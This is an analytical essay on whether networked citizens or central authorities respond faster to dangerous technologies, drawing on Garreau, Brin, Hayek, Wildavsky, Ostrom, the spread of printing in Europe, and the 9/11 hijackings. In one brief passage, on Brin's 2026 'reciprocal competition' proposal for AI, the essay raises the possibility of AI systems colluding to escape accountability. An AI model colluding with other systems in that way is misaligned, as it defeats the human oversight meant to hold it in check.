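# Bottom-up, distributed problem-solving and top-down governance as ways to manage powerful new technologies

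## The argument that networked people outpace authorities

New technologies bring dangers that nobody has handled before. Societies deal with them in two broad ways, and most real cases involve some of each. In top-down governance, a state, a treaty body or a company controls the technology through rules, licences, inspection or restricted access. In distributed response, many people or groups notice a danger and respond to it without orders from a central authority.

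People have long complained that institutions adapt too slowly, and in 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn named this "cultural lag". Since the early 2000s, some American writers have gone further, arguing that ordinary people connected by phones and the internet respond to new dangers faster than legislatures and agencies can. Critics reply that a central authority has to prevent some dangers because there would be no second chance to deal with them.

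### Garreau's three futures

Joel Garreau, a longtime *Washington Post* reporter who later taught at Arizona State University's law school, argued that networked people outpace authorities in *Prevail*, a chapter of his book *Radical Evolution* (2005). The book concerns genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, which he expected people to use on their own bodies and minds. Garreau thought the power of these technologies was growing exponentially. *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* (Thompson, 2007), a review of the book, quotes a doubling every 18 months for information technology. Garreau calls this growth "The Curve" and offers three scenarios for where it leads, each with a real person as its spokesman.

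In the Heaven scenario, put forward by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, machines smarter than people design still smarter machines, humans merge with them, and disease and perhaps death disappear. In the Hell scenario, put forward by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, the same technological growth gives madmen or fools the means of mass killing, and humanity may end within 25 years. Joy wants people to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Garreau objects to both scenarios because they treat technology as determining the outcome, with people having no control over it.

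Joel Garreau took most of his Prevail scenario from Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who gave virtual reality its name. Lanier agrees with Kurzweil that wishing the change away is unlikely to stop it, and with Joy that it could kill people. But he disagrees with both about what follows from an exponential curve. Chips may get cheaper on schedule, but software keeps crashing, and chip prices don't measure whether people have become wiser. Lanier expects sudden changes and reversals, with people doing some of the steering.

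Garreau puts two principles under every version of Prevail, and Lanier adds the third and fourth:

- Humans have a long record of muddling through to improbable futures, against historical forces that seemed certain to win.
- This happens because ordinary people facing overwhelming odds rise to the occasion. Garreau's example is Britain, the "nation of shopkeepers" that defied Nazi Germany.
- Even if technology follows an exponential curve, people can shape its effects on society in largely unpredictable ways.
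- The measure of success is the growing intensity of links between humans, not transistors. Any transformation worth having is social: many people change together, and nobody becomes a lone superman.

Wartime Britain is an awkward example for this argument. Civilians watched for fires and took in evacuees, but the country also relied on conscription, rationing and a centrally directed network of radar stations and fighter squadrons.

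The phrase "links between humans" in the fourth principle could mean almost anything. Lanier traces progress through spoken language, writing, drama, printing, the telephone and the internet, each of which gave people another way to reach one another. He judges each new step by whether it produces interesting group behaviour. Garreau's main example is "swarming", in which crowds coordinate by mobile phone without a leader. In the Philippines in 2000 and 2001, protesters alerted by phone gathered quickly enough to help drive out President Joseph Estrada, whom they accused of corruption. A political scientist in Manila told Garreau that a rally could be assembled in 30 minutes.

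That is impressive speed, but the protesters were responding to a president everyone could already see, so it is little evidence of how networked people would handle a danger that someone first has to discover. Fast communication also helps people who want to do harm. Howard Rheingold, whose writing Garreau relies on for this material, points out that some early adopters used the same equipment to coordinate terrorist attacks.

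Garreau's Prevail scenario leaves room for restraint, and his list of early signs includes several examples of it. Researchers voluntarily stop work that they consider too dangerous. They turn down money for topics that worry them, and from corporations and the military. People around the world come to see certain technologies as worth slowing or stopping, as he writes happened with the use of nuclear weapons after 1950. Governments did much to bring about that nuclear restraint, so at least one of his signs owes much to top-down governance. Other signs, such as chips hitting physical limits, require no human response, so a halt in computer progress would count as a sign of Prevail even if nobody had done anything to meet the challenge.

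Garreau admits that much of this is hope. He describes the scenario as a faith in human cussedness and says that it specifies no path to the good outcome. Thompson, a professor of religion, finds the hope excessive. He argues that people tend to decide in their own favour, and that a balanced book would have had chapters called "Flounder" and "Limit" to counter "Prevail" and "Transcend". He puts this in terms of sin, but the objection works without the theology, because Garreau's second principle covers people who rise to the occasion but not those who exploit it.

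### The claim about speed

The 2005 chapter contains little about whether ordinary people or authorities respond faster. Garreau later made that question central on a Council on Foreign Relations panel with the futurist Michael Rogers, *As Technological Change Accelerates, Can Policy Keep Up?* He said that technology moves faster than culture, and that the gap will keep widening if society's response stays flat while everyone waits for a congressional committee. He had attended conferences where people talked of spending five or ten years to regulate technologies that were already five or ten years old. His hunch was that society could respond faster only in a "bottom-up flock-like way". He objected to hierarchy only because he thought it too slow.

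His historical model was the printing press. Someone looking ahead from the year 1200 would have seen plague and marauding hordes and given up on humanity, but around 1450 movable type gave people a new way to store and share ideas. (The transcript credits this passage to Rogers, but the speaker then describes launching the Prevail Project, which was Garreau's.) His modern examples were eBay, Facebook and Twitter, where millions of people do complicated things without leaders, although each is also a company that writes the rules for its users.

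Garreau also brought up do-it-yourself biology, which bears more directly on dangerous technology. He trusted the hobbyists more than the Food and Drug Administration to find ways of not destroying the human race. He supported this only with his optimism. His other example was human cloning, which he did not expect to see soon because the public found it revolting. Public feeling surely mattered, but legislatures also acted. Britain, for example, made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001.

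The panel discussion produced two decent objections. Rogers said that self-regulation made him nervous because in practice the big corporations do it and the little guy doesn't. An audience member trusted neither bottom-up nor top-down regulation and proposed Britain's fertility regulator as a middle way. She said that its board broadly reflects the public's ethics and that it has changed its approach as the science changed. Nobody gave her a real answer before the discussion moved on.

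Garreau tried to act on his argument. At Arizona State he directed the Prevail Project, which he said in ASU News' *Prevail Project launches global gathering place* was meant to help "accelerate this social response to match or exceed the pace of technological change". Its modest means were a website that offered essays by invited thinkers, discussion groups and recommended reading, and let readers become authors. The announcement included no way to tell whether anyone's response had sped up. On the panel he compared the job with what DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, does for inventions. The comparison is slightly odd for an advocate of leaderless action, since DARPA is a government office with a budget.

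### Brin's case against relying on professionals

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer who has advised American defence and intelligence agencies, came to a similar view by thinking about disasters. He criticises the "professional protector caste", his term for the soldiers, police, intelligence officers and emergency officials who, he says, increasingly see themselves as separate from the people they protect. These professionals specialise in foreseeing and removing threats. But even good foresight eventually fails, he argues, and a society must then absorb the damage and improvise, which a thin layer of experts with few reserves is poorly equipped to do.

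In *The Other Culture War* (2005), Brin contrasts the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the response to Hurricane Katrina. He argues that citizens did most of what worked in 2001, and refers to Elaine Scarry, whose essay on the emergency discusses the passengers of Flight 93. After Katrina, officials stopped people from helping themselves. They turned away doctors and volunteers driving trucks towards New Orleans, and objected when residents hot-wired school buses to evacuate the poor.

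In 2005, Brin credited citizens with "almost every major action that worked that day" on September 11, 2001. In *Forgetting our American Tradition* (2009, revised 2017), he credited them with every one. Disaster research supports a claim closer to the earlier one. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Strength of a City*, evacuees largely started and managed the evacuation around the World Trade Center themselves, and emergency workers assisted them.

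Brin qualifies his argument more than his slogans suggest. He rejects the claim that Katrina proved government inherently incompetent, and notes that skilled officials have handled other emergencies well when they drew on private and individual effort. He doubts that New Yorkers' skills would have been enough if the 2001 crisis had lasted much longer. He admits that the old American posse could turn into a gang of vigilantes and that private military companies can escape the law. He wants skilled professionals "more than ever", with citizens as a reserve. Much of his wish list is equipment that a government would probably have to buy or at least commission, such as rapid public alerts, communication that works when the networks are down, and tools for mutual aid and rumour control.

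In his cases, such as a burning tower or a flooded street, the danger is obvious to everyone nearby, and they can do something useful with their hands. This may not be true of dangerous technologies. His cases don't show whether citizens would do as well against a flaw hidden in software or a virus that nobody has yet identified.

Brin (2026) has since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. In a short statement from January 2026, he is sceptical of state regulation, kill switches, and attempts to teach machines ethical values. He proposes "reciprocal competition", in which AI systems hold one another accountable as rival lawyers, businesses and scientists do. He calls it the only method that ever tamed human predators. But lawyers compete in front of a judge, under rules that a state enforces. Competition between AI systems on that model would also need a court, and Brin does not say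 who would set it up or what would stop the systems from colluding.

### The theory underneath

Garreau and Brin offer little theory, but older work in economics and political science supplies a theory. The first part comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argued against central economic planning. Hayek said that a planner can collect statistics and expert opinion, but much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or which ship sails half empty. People on the spot have this knowledge. It changes constantly, and much of it is lost when someone summarizes it in a report for headquarters.

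In Hayek's example, when a source of tin fails or someone finds a valuable new use for it, the price rises and thousands of users economise, most of them without ever learning why. No authority has to discover the shortage or issue an order.

Half of Hayek's argument about tin also applies to danger, since a nurse on a ward or a programmer maintaining an obscure piece of code may well notice trouble before any ministry does. The other half doesn't apply, because danger has no price. The price of tin shows each buyer how scarce it is and gives them a reason to use less. A warning on the internet doesn't reliably inform or motivate people, because it arrives among false alarms and those who could act on it may have no reason to.

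The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky supplied the second part of the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which distinguishes anticipation from resilience. Brin's essays rely on this distinction, though Brin doesn't name him. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience means absorbing a harm, recovering and learning from it. Wildavsky thought that modern societies overdid anticipation. Many predicted dangers never arrive, and the money spent on them is no longer available when an unpredicted one arrives. A rule that forbids any step until someone has proved it safe also blocks the trials through which people learn what is safe. He still supported anticipation where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. *The Case for Adaptive SOPs in Complex Crises and Unpredictable Operating Environments* makes a similar argument about standard procedures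 in emergency management. Procedures that depend on prediction do badly in disasters that people can't predict, while improvisation often succeeds.

People can learn from an error only if they survive it. Wildavsky's argument is therefore strong for dangers that cause moderate harm many times, but much weaker for a danger that could be fatal the first time it occurs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" concerns this second kind of danger.

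Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who worked together at Indiana University, offered a third option called polycentric governance, in which many independent centres of decision work under some shared rules. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described it in 1961 for American metropolitan areas, where reformers saw the overlapping local governments as a mess and wanted to merge them. Elinor Ostrom later studied police forces to test the reformers' assumption that larger units would work better. In comparable neighbourhoods, small and medium-sized departments generally handled patrol and response at least as well as big ones, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale.

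In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that users had managed for generations without privatising them or handing them to the state. The durable ones had clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small and grew, cheap ways of settling disputes, and a government that at least recognised the users' right to make rules. Larger systems nested local bodies inside wider ones. These systems had enforceable rules, which a swarm of networked people lacks, but they left many decisions to people with local knowledge rather than to a ministry. The successful cases mostly involved groups that could tell members from outsiders and expected to deal with one another for years, unlike strangers who download the same file from the internet.

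Even enthusiasts for leaderless systems tend to see a role for some kind of central direction. Kevin Kelly's *Embrace the Swarm* describes a 1990 conference where about 5,000 people jointly flew a simulated aircraft, each with a virtual joystick, while the computer followed their average choice. Kelly once told the story to illustrate the power of swarms, but here he adds an ending meant to show how "dumb power is not always enough". An Aspen Institute text on emergent systems likewise says that they "aren't replacing authority".

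### Four steps and two clocks

The claim that networked people respond faster covers four separate steps of a response, and a crowd can be excellent at one step and useless at the next.

1. **Notice.** Someone has to see the danger and recognise it as one. Local knowledge and sheer numbers help here. They help much less when only instruments can detect the danger, or when the evidence sits inside a company or a secret programme.
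2. **Decide.** People have to judge whether the alarm is true and what to do about it. Crowds can fail through rumour, through endless argument, or because a few people act on a wrong judgement before anyone can stop them. Brin's vigilantes belong here.
3. **Act.** Somebody has to hold a remedy and be able to use it. Ten thousand people may know about a fault that only the manufacturer can repair.
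4. **Spread.** The remedy has to reach everyone who needs it. One repaired levee protects the whole district behind it, but a dangerous recipe stays dangerous if a single holder refuses to give it up.

Response time is the time that all four steps take together, counted from the first sign of the danger. Harm time runs from that same first sign to damage that nobody can undo. A response succeeds when

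response time = notice + decide + act + spread < harm time.

The inequality separates three comparisons that the advocates tend to conflate. Garreau's project compared society's response with the pace of technological change, and his remarks on the panel compared crowds with authorities. Neither shows whether people get hurt, because that depends on the third comparison, between the speed of the response and the speed of the harm.

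Suppose users spot a fault in a medical device on day 1, and the regulator would have spotted it on day 30 without them. Only the manufacturer can fix the fault, which takes 60 days, and the damage to patients becomes permanent on day 45. The users' warning leads to a fix on day 61, while the regulator's would have led to one on day 90. Both dates are too late, so the 29-day head start doesn't help the patients. If the damage instead became permanent on day 75, only the users' warning would lead to a fix in time.

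When harm follows almost immediately after the first sign of danger, a response that begins at that sign comes too late, however many people join in. Someone has to anticipate the danger and have a remedy in place beforehand. Private groups can prepare too, so this alone doesn't require a central authority, but it removes the crowd's main advantage, which is speed after the event.

Testing the argument on a real case means asking who noticed the danger first, who had the remedy, how long the response took compared with the harm, and what central authorities contributed. Their contribution is easy to underrate because it may come decades before the emergency. DARPA, for example, paid for the early internet long before large numbers of people could use it to work on a problem together.

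## The printing press in Europe, 1450 to 1700

Garreau used the printing press as his historical model, and people who write about artificial intelligence still use it. The case is useful because it is long over, so historians know roughly how printing spread and whom it helped and harmed, and they can date what popes, kings, printers and readers did in response.

### How printing spread

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, counted 205 cities where printers had established presses by 1500, about one in nine of the European cities in his data. The price of books fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Estimates of how many books were printed by 1500 vary widely. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, repeats a figure of nearly eight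 million, while Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, gives about 20 million volumes, and almost 200 million for the following century.

Printing spread this fast even though printers kept the key technique to themselves. Good type needed a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony, and for decades nearly everyone who knew the recipe was a German with some link to Gutenberg's circle. When one of his partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take a press apart so that the heirs couldn't get it. The earliest known published instructions for casting type date from 1540. A set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500. But guilds and governments left the new trade alone at first, so a trained printer with a backer could start work almost anywhere.

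### What the cities gained

Economists had looked for an effect of printing in estimates of national productivity and income, and found none. Dittmar looked at cities instead, combining catalogues of where early books were printed with population figures for European cities at hundred-year intervals. Population is a crude measure of prosperity, but deaths outnumbered births in the towns of this period, so a town could grow only by attracting migrants.

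Cities with an early press grew no faster than others between 1400 and 1500, but they grew faster over the next century. After adjusting for size, ports, universities and other advantages, Dittmar found that a city with a press was about 21 per cent larger by 1600 than one without (a difference of 0.19 on a logarithmic scale).

Printers may have picked cities that were about to grow quickly anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Men who had learned printing in Mainz carried the know-how outward, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects. If such cities grew faster after 1500 but not before, the press is a likely reason. With this method, the estimated effect rises to 0.58, or about 78 per cent. Dittmar found nothing similar when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg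 instead.

The larger estimate is imprecise, though. Its standard error is 0.29, so the 95 per cent range runs from almost no effect to a city about three times as large as it would otherwise have been. The gains also came mostly from ports, where merchants had a use for printed textbooks on arithmetic and bookkeeping. Dittmar's comparison of ports includes only 16 that had presses. The advantage inland was too small to distinguish from chance. It seems fairly safe to say that printing helped trading cities, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

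### Luther and the witch-hunters

The harm is harder to measure, partly because people at the time disagreed about what counted as harm. Martin Luther called printing God's highest gift, while the popes saw it as a way of spreading heresy.

Luther made his Ninety-five Theses public in Wittenberg in 1517, and editions soon appeared in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel. Between 1517 and 1520 his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. A typical Reformation pamphlet had about eight pages, cost little and was easy to hide, and literate people read it aloud to those who couldn't read. Printers seldom shipped pamphlets far and instead reprinted one another's, so people in towns with a press saw many more of them.

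Rubin tested whether having a press made a city more likely to become Protestant. He recorded which European cities had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. After adjusting for factors such as city size, the presence of a bishop and distance from Luther's Wittenberg, he found that a press made no clear difference by 1530, but raised the chance that a city was Protestant by 9.4 percentage points in 1560 and 11.0 in 1600. When he used distance from Mainz as an instrument, as Dittmar had, the effects became 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The abstract of his 2014 published article keeps only the claim about 1600, giving the effect as at least 29 points.

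A jump from nothing to 52 points calls for caution. Rubin argues that the simpler comparison hid the presses' effect because the Church was one of the printers' best customers, so presses clustered around bishops and clergy, in places that were slow to convert. That is plausible, but the larger estimate holds only if distance from Mainz had no other bearing on religion, which nobody can prove. Most of the variation also comes from the Holy Roman Empire, a group of German and neighbouring states, because cities in Spain, Italy or England nearly all had the same religion as the rest of their country.

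Printers also helped to spread witch-hunting, which was much more plainly evil. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was centuries old, but in the fifteenth century some theologians began to describe witches as part of an organised conspiracy with the devil. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, turned this theory into the *Malleus Maleficarum* (1487), a handbook for judges on how to investigate, interrogate and convict. Printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions by 1650.

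Statistical evidence from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire suggests that the book contributed to witch trials. About a quarter of these cities held at least one recorded trial. The analysis follows each city year by year from 1400 until its first trial or 1650. A first trial was more likely if more editions had been printed nearby in the previous decade, if courts in neighbouring cities had tried more people, and if trade routes connected the city well to others. These patterns hold after adjusting for religious battles, bad harvest weather and the independence of local government. The odds in any single year stayed low. Nobody knows who bought the book, so the analysis uses distance from a printing city as a proxy for readership.

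Church and secular authorities shared the blame for this with printers and crowds. Kramer's first edition carried a papal bull, or formal decree, in which Innocent VIII called for action against witches. In 1532 the emperor Charles V listed harmful magic as a capital crime in his new law code. The idea spread from city to city without orders, but it had official approval, and it was magistrates who acted on it.

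### Bulls, indexes and licences

Innocent VIII also issued the first general papal rules on printing, in 1487, the year of Kramer's handbook. The rules were meant to stop heresy, and a manual for hunting witches was not heretical. Leo X went further in 1515 and forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval. The authorities had noticed printing early and could act quickly. Charles V banned Luther's works in 1521, four years after the theses, but several hundred thousand copies were already in circulation.

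Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* distinguishes examining a book before publication from suppressing it afterwards. Leo's decree attempted examination, while the indexes of forbidden books mainly served suppression. The University of Paris issued the first formal index in 1544, and Pope Paul IV issued a Roman one in 1559. More than half of the roughly 1,000 writings he condemned contained nothing against religion and were listed only because of who had written them. Printers and booksellers protested, and a papal commission produced a new version in 1564. Bavaria, Portugal and the southern Low Countries adopted it, but France and most of Germany didn't.

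Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2023), in *Freedom of the Press?*, tested whether such lists worked. They matched the banned authors to a catalogue of all known books printed in Europe up to 1650, then compared these authors' output before and after a ban with that of authors the Church had not banned. After the Paris index of 1544, the number of books by banned authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to the rest. This large drop doesn't fit the popular story that censors were helpless once the press existed.

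Censorship worked best where officials could inspect the shops. Venetian printers worked almost freely until 1547, according to Comino, Galasso and Graziano in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*. Officials later searched the customs house, bookshops and warehouses, fined the owners of prohibited books and burned the stock. Catholic bans did not have this force in Protestant cities. Authors whom the Church had banned, or would later ban, accounted for around 60 per cent of the books printed in the Holy Roman Empire's Protestant cities about 1517, and their share held fairly steady until 1550. Elsewhere, forbidden books circulated secretly or came from presses beyond the censors' reach, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

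The bans also had a downside. Becker and colleagues found that cities whose printers defied them were more likely to attract famous people than cities whose printers obeyed. The cities' tolerance, rather than the printers' defiance, may have attracted these people. Becker and colleagues' 2022 summary nevertheless calls censorship a mixed blessing for the Church, which quelled dissent but lost creative minds.

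England relied on licensing to control printing. From 1557 the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, held a royal charter that gave it control of the trade and the power to search for illegal presses. The system collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced it, and the number of pamphlets rose sharply. The London bookseller George Thomason collected about 22,000 pamphlets and other small publications over the next twenty years. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643, and an act of 1662 limited the number of master printers and required approval before publication. In 1695 the House of Commons let that act lapse for good. Its stated reasons were mostly practical, including the Stationers' monopoly, the intrusive searches and the damage to imported books held at the customs house. The government could still prosecute authors and printers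 for seditious libel, but only after publication.

### Corrections from below

Readers and printers meanwhile found their own ways to deal with bad books. From the 1470s some printers added lists of errata, so that buyers could correct their copies by hand. Rival printers advertised new editions as "corrected", a claim that was only sometimes true. The Antwerp mapmaker Abraham Ortelius asked readers of his 1570 atlas to send him better information, much as users now add corrections to posts on social media. He kept revising the maps for the rest of his life.

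This worked well for coastlines because sailors of every religion wanted them to be accurate. It worked less well when readers wanted to keep an error. Erasmus of Rotterdam left a famous verse about the Trinity out of his Greek New Testament of 1516 because he couldn't find it in any Greek manuscript. His critics were outraged. Someone then produced a Greek manuscript that contained the verse, probably a very recent one, and Erasmus added the verse in 1522. It stayed in most Protestant Bibles for centuries, but scholars now regard it as a late addition, so pressure from readers had made his text less accurate.

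Scholars also corrected one another by letter. In the 1630s and 1640s the friar Marin Mersenne, in Paris, passed problems and objections between people such as Descartes, Fermat and Hobbes. Henry Oldenburg did similar work in London as secretary of the Royal Society. These networks needed no licence from a ruler, but they relied on postal services, many of which governments had set up or chartered. Letters abroad could also make a government suspicious. In 1667, during a war with the Dutch, the English government locked Oldenburg in the Tower of London for several weeks because of his foreign correspondence.

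The first learned journals grew out of this world in 1665. Nobody had planned the scientific journal as a remedy for unreliable print, but both of these journals depended partly on the state. Denis de Sallo started the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris in January, with a royal privilege. The authorities stopped it after three months because its book reviews had made enemies, and a new editor revived it the following year with the support of Louis XIV's minister Colbert. Oldenburg started the *Philosophical Transactions* in March as a private venture, but he still needed permission to print. The Royal Society could grant this under its royal charter, and it wanted some of its members to look over the contents first.

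Copyright depended on the state. When licensing lapsed in 1695, London booksellers lost the legal backing for their monopoly and complained that pirates were ruining them. They lobbied until Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, in force from 1710, which gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights, sole permission to print it for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive. The Stationers' guild had long kept a register of who owned which title, which was enough to govern its own members, but binding everyone else took a statute and the courts.

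Witch-hunting is the hardest test, because the errors killed people. Seventy-six years after Kramer's handbook, in 1563, the physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on the trials, arguing that many of the accused were ill or deluded. The Jesuit Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned women, published another in 1631, showing that torture could make anyone confess. Printers distributed both books as readily as they had Kramer's, but no judge was obliged to stop because a book had been refuted, and some of the worst persecutions in Germany took place between 1563 and 1631.

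Where the killing of accused witches stopped early, a strong central court had usually intervened. The Spanish Inquisition sent Alonso de Salazar Frías to investigate a witch panic in the Basque country, and he reported that he had found no proof of witchcraft. In 1614 his superiors imposed rules of evidence that nearly ended executions for witchcraft under their jurisdiction. In France, the high court in Paris made appeals automatic in witchcraft cases and overturned many of the sentences. Local people had noticed the injustice, but they needed a higher court to act on what they knew.

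### Whether print itself made texts reliable

Historians disagree about how much of the improvement came from the technology. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print changed intellectual life by producing many near-identical copies. Scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a book, so texts tended to decay. A printed edition fixed the text, a property she called typographical fixity. Readers far apart could spot the same mistake on the same page and report it, so the next edition could be better than the last.

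Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books had no such fixity. Printers corrected pages in the middle of a run and bound the old sheets together with the new, so copies of the same edition differed. Pirates reprinted books carelessly. A Frankfurt reprint of Galileo's *Sidereus Nuncius* (1610), which described the moon's appearance, replaced his engravings of it with crude woodcuts. Johns argued that people had to make print trustworthy, through guild registers, reputations, standards of conduct in printing houses and bodies such as the Royal Society. The two historians debated this in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, and neither changed the other's mind.

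Eisenstein and Johns disagree less than their quarrel suggests. An errata list is useful only if most copies contain the same errors, which supports Eisenstein. But a press reproduces false claims as faithfully as true ones, so readers needed some other reason to believe what they read. Johns has the better case on this point, which matters for the claim that networked people fix things quickly. Reliability depended on new institutions, so it took much longer to develop than the few decades after 1450 it would have taken if the press alone had been enough.

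### How long the response took

How long Europe took to respond to the problems of printing depends on the starting date. The first learned journals appeared 215 years after Gutenberg's press, but few people saw the press as a serious danger in 1450. For the religious conflict, Luther's theses of 1517 are a fairer starting point.

| Event | Year | Years after the theses |
|---|---|---|
| German Peasants' War begins | 1524 | 7 |
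| War between the emperor and Protestant princes | 1546 | 29 |
| Peace of Augsburg | 1555 | 38 |
| French wars of religion begin | 1562 | 45 |
| Edict of Nantes | 1598 | 81 |
| Thirty Years' War begins | 1618 | 101 |
| Peace of Westphalia | 1648 | 131 |
| First learned journals | 1665 | 148 |
| English licensing ends | 1695 | 178 |
| Copyright statute in force | 1710 | 193 |

If irreversible damage means the first mass killing, the harm time was about seven years. Estimates of the deaths go up to 100,000 for the Peasants' War, from two to four million for the French wars, and from about four and a half to eight million for the Thirty Years' War, mostly from hunger and disease. The response took between four and nineteen decades, depending on what counts as a response, which on any reading was too late for millions of people.

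Rulers made the three agreements that did most to limit the fighting, the Peace of Augsburg, the Edict of Nantes and the Peace of Westphalia. Private writers had seen the need earlier, but they couldn't enforce their ideas. In 1554, for example, Sebastian Castellio, a scholar in Basel, published a plea against killing heretics. Errata lists and journals were ways to correct factual mistakes, but the armies weren't fighting over mistakes of that kind.

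Printing wasn't the only cause of any of this. Followers of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus fought a religious war from 1419 to 1434, before Gutenberg had printed anything, and sixteenth-century princes had plenty of worldly reasons to fight. Dittmar makes the more limited argument, which seems right, that German and Dutch cities with early presses grew slowly during long periods when war was destroying towns. Those wars weren't just bad luck, because print had helped spread the religious division behind them. The cities lost some of what they gained from the press to conflicts it had made worse.

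### The press in arguments about AI

The media theorist Jeff Jarvis draws hope from this history in the World Economic Forum interview *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*. He says that people at first distrusted print because anybody could produce a pamphlet and nobody could tell where it came from, so they relied on people they knew. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper arrived only around 1600. He asks about controlling AI, "Well, why do you want to? To what end?" He thinks the danger lies in what people do with machines, and he wants historians, ethicists and anthropologists in the discussion.

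Jarvis is right that nobody in 1450 could have designed the newspaper. But by his dates, 150 years passed between the invention of the press and the forms that made good use of it, and those years included the Peasants' War, the French Wars of Religion and a large share of the witch trials. Protecting the victims of such events is one answer to his question about what control was for.

The R Street Institute's *Our Gutenberg Moment* draws on Adam Thierer, an analyst there, who opposes treating AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe. It argues that solutions are more likely to come from "decentralized, bottom-up experimentation" and gives the example of AI companies that keep revising their content policies and safeguards. The history of journals and errata supports experimenting, but the example is a poor fit because a company that restricts its own product is exercising central control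 over everyone who uses it. The closest equivalent in the history of printing is the Stationers' Company, which policed its own trade and profited greatly from doing so.

Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) uses the same history to argue for government oversight. It argues that nobody can control a technology once it has spread, so governments should supervise its effects through audits, transparency and new expert agencies. Some of its history is wrong. It compares Gutenberg's press to open-source technology, which others can copy and improve, but the casting of type remained a trade secret for decades. It says that every major European city had a press within fifty years, but 40 of the 100 largest cities had none in 1500. It also presents Leo X's decree of 1515 as a clumsy early attempt to deal with effects, but the decree required the Church to approve every book before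 publication, when it could not yet have had any.

For roughly the first decade, only a few men in Mainz knew how to make good type, and an authority that understood what was coming might have controlled printing through them. None tried, and it is hard to see how anyone could have known. By the time rulers understood the danger, printers were working under hundreds of different jurisdictions, and printers elsewhere profited from a ban in Paris. The same difficulty arises with other technologies that people can copy. Central control of the press worked poorly across borders, though it still sharply reduced the printing of banned authors where officials could enforce it. Useful institutions also developed that no official had planned.

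This history can't show that a slow response is good enough for every technology. A pamphlet does harm by persuading people, and it has to persuade many of them before it can start a war. That gave Europeans time to respond, and they needed nearly all of it. Even the Thirty Years' War left most of the continent's people alive, along with the universities, postal routes and printing houses that the survivors used to build something better. If one person could use a technology to do as much damage as that war in a month, there would be no such time to respond. A society that took 148 years to develop the learned journal would need its remedy ready beforehand.

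## The hijackings of 11 September 2001

Europeans had decades to respond to the problems of printing, but the people aboard the four airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001 had between about 17 and 47 minutes. Nineteen members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda seized the planes to crash them into American landmarks. They flew two into the towers of the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, the military headquarters near Washington. The fourth, United Airlines Flight 93, crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers attacked the hijackers.

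Brin's praise for the passengers of Flight 93 draws on Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard. Her *Citizenship in Emergency* (Boston Review, 2002) compares their flight with American Airlines Flight 77, which hit the Pentagon. She wrote before the official inquiry had finished, and some of the times she gives are wrong. The best source for the times is *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report.

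### Two flights, minute by minute

| Time | American 77 | United 93 |
|---|---|---|
| 8:20 | Takes off from Washington Dulles | Waits to take off from Newark |
| 8:42 | Flies normally | Takes off, more than 25 minutes late |
| 8:51–8:54 | Hijackers seize the plane | Flies normally |
| 8:56 | Transponder goes off and controllers lose the plane | Flies normally |
| 9:12 | Renee May, a flight attendant, phones her mother, who alerts the airline | Flies normally |
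| 9:16–9:26 | Barbara Olson, a passenger, phones her husband | Pilots receive a warning to guard the cockpit (9:24) |
| 9:28 | Flies towards Washington unnoticed | Hijackers attack |
| 9:32 | Dulles controllers spot a fast, unidentified plane | A hijacker announces that there is a bomb |
| 9:34 | The military learns by chance that the plane is missing | Aviation headquarters learns of the hijacking |
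| 9:37 | Hits the Pentagon | Passengers begin phoning their families |
| 9:57 | | Passengers attack the hijackers |
| 10:03 | | Crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:07 | | The military first hears of the hijacking |

The passengers on Flight 93 fought back, and as far as anyone knows, those on Flight 77 did not. Flight 93 stayed in the air for only 35 minutes after it was hijacked, compared with up to 47 for Flight 77, but its passengers had much better information. The Commission describes calls from only two people on Flight 77. One of them, Barbara Olson, learned about the two earlier crashes from her husband, the solicitor general of the United States, but nobody knows whether she managed to tell anyone else.

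Controllers in Indianapolis saw Flight 77 vanish from their screens and assumed it had crashed, because they hadn't heard about the other hijackings. It reappeared on radar at 9:05, flying east, but they were looking for it to the west.

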